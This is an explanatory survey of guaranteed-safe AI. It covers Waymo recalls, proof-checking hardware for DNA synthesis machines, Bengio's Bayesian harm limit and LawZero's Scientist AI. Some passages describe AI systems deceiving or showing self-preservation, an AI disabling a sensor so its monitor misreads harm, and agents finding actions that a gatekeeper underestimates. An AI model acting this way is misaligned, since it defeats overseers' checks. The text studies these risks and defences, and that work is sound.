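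Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where its cars could go in bad weather and to update their maps. These limits narrow the conditions in which the cars drive, but they help only while somebody watches the weather and keeps the maps current. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A mistake in shared software can affect every car in a fleet at once, although a correction can also be sent to all of them in a single update.

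This kind of upkeep is harder for roadworks, which appear and move faster than most features on a map. Motor1 reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 incidents of its cars driving onto closed freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo had already stopped using freeways in May, and it returned to them in July.

The corrections did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". No one was injured, but the department was concerned about the people working in the closed lanes, who had no say in how the cars were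 tested or corrected.

Waymo's update for school buses had a similar history. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for illegally passing stopped buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that federal regulators began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had failed.

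Another repair took Waymo half a year. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction for a police officer's hand signal. According to the filing described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

A gatekeeper could easily enforce a rule against entering a closed lane or ignoring an officer's signal. But the car would still have to recognise the closure from cones and lights, or keep track of an officer its sensors could no longer detect. A proof would rule out some errors in applying the rule, but engineers would need evidence from real roads to show that the car correctly detects when the rule applies.

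These cases also show the value of outside oversight. A school district collected evidence that an update had not worked, and the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways when the company's corrections proved inadequate. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV will then review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

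## DNA synthesis machines: provable hardware against misuse

A DNA synthesis machine reads a genetic sequence from a computer file and builds the matching molecule. Some companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can also buy small *benchtop* machines to make their own. Most customers want DNA for ordinary research, but someone could try to obtain material for a biological weapon. A guarantee for a synthesis machine therefore has to hold against someone who is trying to defeat it, perhaps with the help of a powerful AI, whereas the guarantee for a self-driving car mainly has to allow for other people's mistakes.

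In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building a secure computer into each DNA synthesis machine. The computer would check a proof that each action meets stated rules, and without a valid proof the machine would do nothing. They want the same protection for other dangerous equipment, including drones, robots and the processors that run AI.

### Contracts that hardware enforces

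The design has four main parts:

- *Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a specification. George Necula proposed it in 1998 for much simpler properties than safety.
- A *provable contract* is a set of rules that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is equipment that can act only as its provable contract allows.
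- A *provable meta-contract* limits how people may write or change other contracts. For example, it could fix a voting procedure for updates.

Tegmark and Omohundro want a machine that is physically unable to break its contract, whereas an ordinary contract relies on courts to punish people who break it. They compare the result to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

The owner of a synthesis machine can also open the case and try to run the mechanism without the checker, so the machine would need sensors for signs of tampering, such as changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration or electric fields. If the sensors detect an attack, the secure computer erases its cryptographic keys (*zeroisation*). The machine must be unable to work without those keys. It could also warn other machines on its network, blow a fuse that permanently disables it, or destroy dangerous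 material inside it.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this protection creates a new weakness. A vandal could disable a hospital's machine just by setting off its sensors.

Parts of the design already exist. Apple and Intel build protected areas into their chips to store keys and run sensitive code, but without proofs that these areas can resist every attack. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a machine's sensors detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an unsolved problem. They also describe an attack that the sensors might miss because it happens before the machine is finished. The attacker adds a tiny capacitor to a chip's design, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a backdoor. Preventing this requires protecting the factory too.

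### Who would have to refuse

Tegmark and Omohundro test their idea on a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to carry out an attack with a virus. They claim that provable infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

| Request | What must refuse it | Proof it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| A customer orders processors for AI | Chip factory | The processors have provable safety checks |
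| The group runs an AI program in a data centre | The processors | The program has a safety certificate |
| The group asks an AI to design a virus | The design AI | The design is safe for humans |
| A laboratory tries to make the DNA | DNA synthesis machine | The synthesis is safe |
| The group launches drones | Drone control system | The flight is safe |
| The group uses bots to spread its message | Media platforms | A human is behind each account |

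A refusal at any of the first five stages could stop the attack, even if another stage failed. But some of the proofs are much harder than others. A processor can check a certificate with well-understood cryptography, while proving that a design is safe for humans requires facts about biology that may not be available.

The attackers may also be able to skip some stages, such as asking an AI for a design if they already have one, or using bots if they have no message to spread. Synthesis is harder to avoid. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the companies that make DNA as one of the few chokepoints between knowledge on a computer and a biological capability.

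### Can anyone prove that a sequence is safe?

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answered, argued in 2024 that nobody could supply the proof in the fourth row. No synthesis machine, drone or comparable device comes with one. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so he would expect several to be in use if they were even remotely practical.

The closest example Dickson found was the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the software would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover the physics of the landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since about half of these missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50%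 to 40%.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating several years of a human body's life. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, choosing an unusually simple one to make the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

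Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make verification fast and cheap. Dickson agrees that AI will help people find proofs, but he thinks most of the difficulty lies in the model and the specification. Experts have spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he doubts that expert-level AI would transform it quickly. If the work has to wait for superintelligence, it will come too late to protect against the first dangerous systems. Work on seL4 supports part of his argument, since AI agents have become useful for proofs but people still have to judge what the theorems mean.

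Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, criticized the same proposal. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he estimated that it would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't yet know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does. A world model doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

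He also wrote the "risible" comment about over-approximations on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He had attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but declined an offer to become a co-author. Elsewhere he challenged the programme's supporters to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his research on biosecurity. This is difficult because people who defend against dangerous organisms may need to study them, and nobody can tell from a sequence what its user intends.

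### Omohundro's narrower version

In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system to work out which sequences are safe for humans. They assumed that a biosafety board or a similar body would list the safe sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. Their paper doesn't make this clear. It requires AI-made designs to be "provably safe for humans", so the critics had good reason to read it as they did.

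Dalrymple and colleagues suggest yet another rule, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These proposals ask very different things of biologists.

| The machine makes a sequence only if | What people have to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless | How any sequence could affect people | Nobody can model this well enough |
| The sequence is not on a list of known dangers | Which sequences are dangerous | The list omits dangers that nobody has recognised |
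| An authority has approved the sequence | Which sequences are safe enough to approve | Every new design has to wait for approval |

Omohundro suggests that the authority could approve a sequence with a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The machine's specification is then:

for every sequence s, the machine makes s ⇒ s has a valid signature

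The signature rule is a statement about the machine alone, much like the rule that shuts the tank's valve above a reading of 94 cm. Proving it therefore doesn't require a description of everything the machine might affect. One commenter on Dickson's critique pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended without such a description, but would need one to prove that it threatens nothing else in the world.

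Approved lists also partly answer Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about over-approximation. The rule treats every unapproved sequence as dangerous, so it is sound if the authority makes no mistakes. It is useful only if the authority can keep up with researchers. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, too many for any authority to review in advance. It would have to consider each new design on request, which could delay much harmless research.

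The board could speed up approvals by using software that approves most requests automatically. But that software would have to distinguish harmful sequences from harmless ones, which is the original problem. Provable hardware can ensure that nobody bypasses the approval decisions, but it can't make them more accurate.

The signature rule also depends on two outside conditions. The authority must keep its key secret, and nobody must find a way to forge signatures. Omohundro acknowledges that cryptographers cannot prove the second condition outright. They assume that certain calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, but an attacker with a large quantum computer could reverse some of them.

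Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety without proof is unrealistic. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. However, the violation may occur only in a situation that fits the axioms but cannot happen in reality. If the tank's engineer forgot to write down the limit on inflow, she could not prove that the tank never overflows, because her axioms would allow a flood, but the real tank would be as safe as before. A missing proof indicates a real danger only if the axioms describe the real machine closely, and Dickson doubts that anyone can write such axioms.

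### Checking the machine itself

A valid proof applies to a machine's design, but a buyer also needs to know that the physical machine matches that design. Dickson points out that the machine could have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. To rule these out, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Giving inspectors that much access would create security risks. He concludes that any guarantee about a physical device has to come with intensive, continuing inspection.

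Omohundro proposes automating much of this work. Sensors would monitor for tampering, and signed records would track each component from the factory through every repair. This could reduce the need for repeated visits after delivery, but someone would still have to inspect the factory and check that the sensors work and that the records describe the right components.

An attacker could also exploit what the engineers' model leaves out. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. A program that repeatedly reads some memory cells can change the contents of nearby cells it isn't allowed to access. This can happen in the physical chip even though the digital model rules it out. Omohundro proposes including the physics in the model, which makes the proof more relevant but the modelling much more laborious.

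A similar disagreement arose over bridges. Omohundro noted that engineers use precise rules to build bridges that last for centuries, and that a computer could check whether an AI's design follows those rules. A commenter replied that the rules work because bridge builders want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that formal models would have to cover every action open to a specified class of attackers.

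Another commenter had seen this kind of work in cryptography, where researchers have been defining attackers and proving security for decades but still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or use a faulty definition of security. Synthesis machines would present the same difficulty, and their moving parts and chemistry would add to it.

### An unpickable lock

In 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 projects to prepare for provably safe technology. They expected future AI to be able to write verified software in an afternoon, so they recommended working on specifications and demonstrations instead of building large systems with existing tools. They also thought governments would act only after an AI had caused serious harm, and they wanted plans ready by then.

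Several of the projects would help protect a synthesis machine. One would create tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and other components with proven security properties. Others would produce a formal model of mechanical engineering, a library of reusable safety specifications, and small demonstration networks such as a provably secure camera system.

The most concrete project was a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. In an ordinary lock, the part that reads the key also checks it, so a lockpicker can feel for the correct pattern. Omohundro would separate reading from checking so that nothing within the lockpicker's reach reveals the pattern. The designers would also have to define "picking". One commenter asked whether the definition would cover a device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors.

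Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt the lock or that it would fail in design, manufacture or use by the end of 2026. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, and they agreed that success would require at least three matching locks. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The lack of a project shows how little practical work had begun on provable hardware, though it is poor evidence that such a lock is impossible. A synthesis machine would be a much more ambitious target than a lock.

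### How companies screen orders today

In practice, protection against misuse relies mainly on *synthesis screening*. When a customer orders DNA, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks whether the customer seems legitimate, then fills, delays or rejects the order. According to ChinaTalk, many of the major companies do this voluntarily, but others do not.

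Screening takes into account who is ordering, which a proof about the sequence alone would miss. An order that is reasonable from a vaccine laboratory may be alarming from a stranger with no laboratory. US government guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that companies verify every recipient of a *sequence of concern* (one that could contribute to serious harm) and that everyone involved keep records of transfers, which can help investigators if something goes wrong.

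The guidance also covers benchtop machines. It recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, under a 2024 federal framework manufacturers should build this check into the machine as a required step and compare each sequence with regularly updated databases.

This is close to the gatekeeper that Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it blocks known dangers instead of allowing only approved sequences, and it requires no mathematical proof that an owner cannot get around it. Its database also needs regular updates, because a machine with an old one won't detect a danger that scientists identified last month.

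### What the US required in 2025 and 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal funding for the life sciences would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). These suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and protected their data (*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*).

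The framework set conditions for federally funded buyers. A supplier that had no such customers could ignore it.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the order also called for enforcement mechanisms. Officials had 180 days to propose legislation extending beyond federally funded research. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate synthesis, including benchtop machines.

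The 90 days ended in August 2025, but the government had not replaced the framework by July 2026, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. The framework's legal status in the meantime was unclear. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the 2025 order as revoking the funding requirements, yet companies still faced a change that the framework had scheduled for 13 October 2026.

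From that date, suppliers would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying this standard. The change addresses a weakness of lists but brings companies closer to the problem that Dickson described. They can look for functions already known to be harmful without simulating a human body, but nobody can give them a complete test for harmful functions that scientists have yet to discover.

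Pressure for a binding law grew during 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that on 3 June scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. According to ChinaTalk, the supporters included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ChinaTalk also describes a bipartisan Senate bill and a narrower House bill.

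The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a new executive branch policy on DNA screening that covers federally funded science (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). NTI considers the policy workable but says Congress still has to extend screening to everyone else.

### One unprotected machine

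Even perfect protection on one laboratory's machine adds little safety if an attacker can use another laboratory's machine. ChinaTalk warns of the same problem among companies that sell DNA, where a single supplier with weak controls can defeat the system for everyone. It also reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. A US law alone would leave many suppliers uncovered.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers could still get DNA cheaply and easily.

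Extending ordinary screening to the companies that don't screen can do more good than perfecting it at those that do. Suppose that 80% of companies screen their orders, and that 90% of these would recognise a particular dangerous order. Then 72% of all companies would stop it. Provable hardware that made the existing screening infallible would raise this figure to 80%, whereas having every company screen at the present standard would raise it to 90%.

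The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which companies screen orders. An attacker who knows can order from a company that doesn't screen, and the 72% then offers no protection. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which companies might let an order through. This conflicts with an attractive feature of provable hardware, which is that anyone can check the proof. If every protected machine came with a public proof, attackers could more easily identify the unprotected ones.

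Universal protection would require many people outside the laboratory to act. Manufacturers would have to redesign their machines, and somebody would have to replace or disable older ones. Governments would need inspectors, approval boards and laws against unprotected imports. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan needs global industry standards, while Dalrymple has expressed doubts about worldwide coordination.

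Screening could spread to other countries without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the US made screening a condition of access to its market, foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep their American customers. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures. Such rules give companies with international customers a good reason to screen, but they have little effect on a supplier that sells only at home.

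Partial coverage can still stop careless attackers, but it can't support the claim that a provably safe machine prevents bioterrorism.

### Could a contract include the people outside?

Protected machines would cost manufacturers money, taxpayers would fund the approval boards, and researchers would have to wait for permission. Most of the benefit would go to the public. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable contracts could deal with this mismatch by making each participant face the externalities of its actions. They even suggest these contracts could completely eliminate *social dilemmas*, situations in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each person has a reason not to.

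Suppose a market has two manufacturers of benchtop machines. Protecting its machines would cost each manufacturer $2 million a year. If a manufacturer leaves its machines unprotected, the expected harm from misuse is $1.5 million a year to each manufacturer, through damage to the industry, and $10 million a year to the public. A manufacturer that acts alone would spend $2 million to save itself $1.5 million, so it does nothing. If both protect their machines, each spends $2 million and saves $3 million.

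A provable contract could solve this problem. Each manufacturer would agree to protect its machines if the other did too, and the hardware would prevent either from cheating. Each company would gain $1 million a year, and the public would avoid $20 million in expected harm.

Now suppose that each unprotected product line costs each company only $0.5 million. Joint protection would cost each company $2 million and save it $1 million, so neither would sign the contract. Protection would still spare the public $20 million in harm for a total cost of $4 million, but the public isn't a party to the contract. A government would have to account for the public's interest, either by requiring protection or by charging the companies for the risk they create.

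Provable hardware could make such a law easier to enforce, but people would still have to estimate the $10 million, decide who deserves compensation and find a way to compel foreign manufacturers to take part. A charge would also do little to deter terrorists, because they want to cause the harm it is meant to discourage.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the social design of these contracts requires enormous work, and that companies often gain influence over the officials who regulate them. Hopkins identifies the same risk for screening rules. The risk would be especially serious for provable contracts, since whoever could change the rules would control what every protected machine can make. A meta-contract could set the voting procedure for such changes, but people would first have to agree on who gets a vote.

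## A Bayesian limit on harm: refusing actions that a plausible theory calls dangerous

Dickson doubted that anyone could model the human body well enough to prove a DNA sequence safe. The guaranteed safe AI programme's main answer to such doubts is to have an AI system keep many theories about the world instead of one, weight them by the evidence, and refuse any action that would be likely to cause harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this rule actually limits risk.

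In one thought experiment, a committee of wise people has theories that all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong, because the member with the right theory may be in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true risk can't exceed that estimate. But with enough theories, at least one will predict disaster for almost any action, so the committee also needs a rule for ignoring implausible ones.

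In GS AI terms, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the safety specification, and the verifier compares the estimated risk with a threshold. A gatekeeper runs this check whenever the AI proposes an action.

### Three theories about a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the tank's valve and proposes to open it for a minute. It has three theories about the water supply.

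| Theory | Weight | Chance of overflow if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is steady | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The pressure varies | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| A surge is coming | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0087, and the worst case is 0.6. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses any action with a risk above 0.05. The valve opens if the gatekeeper ignores theories with a weight below 5%, because the highest remaining estimate is 0.02, but it stays shut if the gatekeeper keeps all three. The decision therefore depends on whether the gatekeeper counts a theory that is 99% likely to be false.

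### How evidence changes the weights

Each theory τ starts with a *prior* weight P(τ), which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive. After the AI has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory a new weight:

w(τ) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / (the sum of the same product over all theories)

Here P(D | τ) is the probability that theory τ assigned to the data. Weight shifts toward theories that predicted the data well. Let h(τ) be the probability, under theory τ, that the proposed action causes harm, and let τ₀ be the true theory. The gatekeeper needs a limit on h(τ₀) without knowing which theory is true.

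### The limit for independent data

Observations are independent if each is a fresh draw from the same source, like repeated flips of one coin. Let c be the theory with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ), which favours theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues prove that there is a number N such that, after N or more observations:

h(τ₀) ≤ h(c)

The proof has two steps. With independent data, the true theory τ₀ eventually outweighs every other, so w(τ₀) ≥ w(c). Because c has the largest product of weight and estimated harm, w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(τ₀) × h(τ₀). Since c has no more weight than τ₀ but at least as large a product, its estimate of harm must be at least as high.

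For the tank, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so c is the surge theory and the gatekeeper refuses. If further evidence reduced the surge theory's weight below about 0.003, the limit would fall to 0.02 and the valve could open.

The theorem gives no way to determine when the gatekeeper has reached N, which depends on how differently the theories predict the data. If a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a 60% chance, 500 flips typically favour the truth by a factor of about 27,000. But suppose one theory of the water supply predicts a surge about once in a million minutes, another predicts none, and they otherwise agree. Two years without a surge would shift their relative weights by less than a factor of three. Evidence about rare disasters accumulates slowly, and these are often what people most want a guarantee to cover.

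### The limit for dependent data

The data an AI gathers while acting are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may therefore never outweigh the others, but it's unlikely to lose most of its weight. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, w(τ₀) never falls below δ × P(τ₀).

To see why, consider how a rival theory gains on the truth. Each observation z multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the truth's, by P(z | rival)/P(z | τ₀). On average over the observations that the true theory produces, this factor is:

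Σ P(z | τ₀) × P(z | rival)/P(z | τ₀) = Σ P(z | rival) ≤ 1

On average, therefore, rivals don't gain on the truth and 1/w(τ₀) doesn't rise. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to a share price. If a share had a better chance than that of multiplying k-fold, an investor could buy it, wait and expect a profit, which is impossible if its price doesn't rise on average. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result.

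The gatekeeper can now decide which theories to keep. It lists them from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ₀), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action:

h(τ₀) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories kept

The true theory's weight stays above α, and the combined weight can't exceed 1, so the gatekeeper keeps that theory and takes its estimate into account.

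For the tank, suppose the three theories started with equal weights of 1/3.

| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Limit on harm | Valve | Guaranteed chance of never dropping the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Steady | 0.001 | Opens | about 70% |
| 0.05 | Steady, varying | 0.02 | Opens | about 85% |
| 0.016 | Steady, varying | 0.02 | Opens | about 95% |
| 0.003 | All three | 0.6 | Stays shut | about 99% |

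On the same evidence, the gatekeeper allows the action if the designer accepts 95% confidence and refuses it if the designer wants 99%. A 5% cut-off guarantees only about 85% confidence. With 1,000 initially equally weighted theories, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005, so the gatekeeper would have to consider theories with very little evidence behind them.

### The exploding bandit

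Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated "bandit", a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the AI can see. A hidden list specifies which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and the AI initially weights them equally. It tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards, and it learns more about the list from each noisy reward.

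The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set near the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. Profitable arms are therefore also dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 actions, or when the gatekeeper rejects all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four gatekeepers at different risk thresholds. Two used the limits for independent and dependent data, one used the weighted average, and one "cheated" by using the true theory. The cheating gatekeeper almost never let the machine explode when the threshold was low, but often did at a threshold of 0.1, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

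With α near 1, the dependent-data rule rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data rule was about as restrictive as the dependent-data rule with a low α, even though its assumptions were false in this setting.

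The experiment gives little reason to prefer the new rules to a simple average, even under favourable conditions where the true theory was always on the list and the AI could calculate every weight. A 95% guarantee would also have required an α below 0.00005, which is probably well within the range where the gatekeeper rejects nearly every action.

In another test, the AI chose arms at random without a gatekeeper. With larger values of α, the rule's limit was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the limit was usually below the true risk. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

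### What keeps the limit valid

The true theory has to be on the list with some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it is missing. An AI observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The weights never settle, and the AI repeatedly becomes almost certain of one wrong theory and then of the other. If heads means harm, the AI will sometimes greatly underestimate the risk.

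Somebody therefore has to add theories as the world changes, for example when the water company installs a new kind of pump. Each new theory leaves less prior weight for the others, so keeping the same confidence requires a lower α, which leads to more refusals.

People also have to say what counts as harm. The method needs a source of information about harm, though not a complete written rule, and Bengio and colleagues leave that source to future work. They suggest treating different readings of a natural-language rule as different theories, so that ambiguity makes the gatekeeper more cautious. This helps when the wording is vague, but if nobody reports floods in the neighbour's field as harm, nothing makes the AI avoid them.

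The evidence must also be accurate. Suppose one theory says "H is 1 when the tank overflows" and another says "H is 1 when the sensor reports an overflow". While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the AI disables the sensor, an unreported overflow is evidence for the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. With a low enough α, the gatekeeper is very likely to keep both theories while the sensor works. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper can refuse the first attempt to tamper. Engineers would still have to maintain the sensor and check its records, since it can fail without tampering.

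The calculation must also be feasible. The AI must weight a vast number of theories and find the most pessimistic plausible one before each action. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate these steps, so the guarantee would depend on the networks' accuracy. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to find those whose danger the networks underestimate. Engineers would need to keep testing the networks against the agent, especially after either changes.

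### Who bears the cost of refusals

If the gatekeeper keeps the valve shut because of a possible surge, the neighbours downhill are safer, but the people who use the water go without. At the average risk of 0.0087, refusing is worthwhile only if an overflow would do more than about 115 times as much harm as the minute of water does good. That could be the case for a tank above a hospital's electrical room but not for one in an empty field.

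Whoever sets α and the risk threshold makes this comparison, because the theorem doesn't include it. An operator who profits from the action and doesn't pay for flood damage has a reason to set both too high. A regulator blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to set them too low.

Some refusals may prevent no harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and they list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. One possible solution is a human mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, but upkeep would then also require the mentor's time.

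Refusing actions needn't make an AI agent less useful if the rules are clear. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested "symbolic" guardrails, which enforce explicit rules in ordinary code, on agents in narrow fields. Without guardrails, the agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Adding them left the agents at least as useful on all three benchmarks, though several of the gains were too small to rule out chance. This is good evidence for enforcing a rule such as "never open the valve above 94 cm", but much weaker evidence for a gatekeeper that has to estimate harm from uncertain theories.

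### From the harm limit to Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has since developed the idea into a design called *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve, among other uses, as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another AI's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones.

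Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such systems. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. Reports of its initial funding range from $30 million in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* to $40 million in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Gates Foundation added a grant that August. According to Goldman's (2026) *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin" by January 2026.

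Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act. Its method has two main parts:

- *Contextualization* changes the training data. The statement "the pressure is steady" becomes "the water company wrote that the pressure is steady", unless somebody has measured it. The system then has to work out whether the claim is true, so it learns from what people write without simply imitating them.
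- *Consequence invariance* changes the training process. LawZero would never reward the system for what happens as a result of its answers. If it rewarded the system whenever a flood warning came true, the system could gain by causing floods.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that such a system might withhold information but would not lie. That would help with an agent finding loopholes in its gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper would at least not cooperate with the agent.

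### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for this design. Its guardrail compares the chances of harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. If these are 0.87% and 0.1%, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 8.8. A fixed 5% limit would allow the answer, but a rule against doubling the odds would block it.

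This guardrail uses the weighted average of the theories, whereas the 2024 rule used the most pessimistic plausible one. A surge theory with a weight of 1% can therefore no longer block an action by itself, although it still raises the average. The designers have to add the extra caution by setting a strict threshold. The comparison also assumes that silence is the safer choice. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

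Their main theorem concerns the possibility that training produces a predictor that hides harm. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, raises the odds of harm by more than a set amount. The theorem states:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

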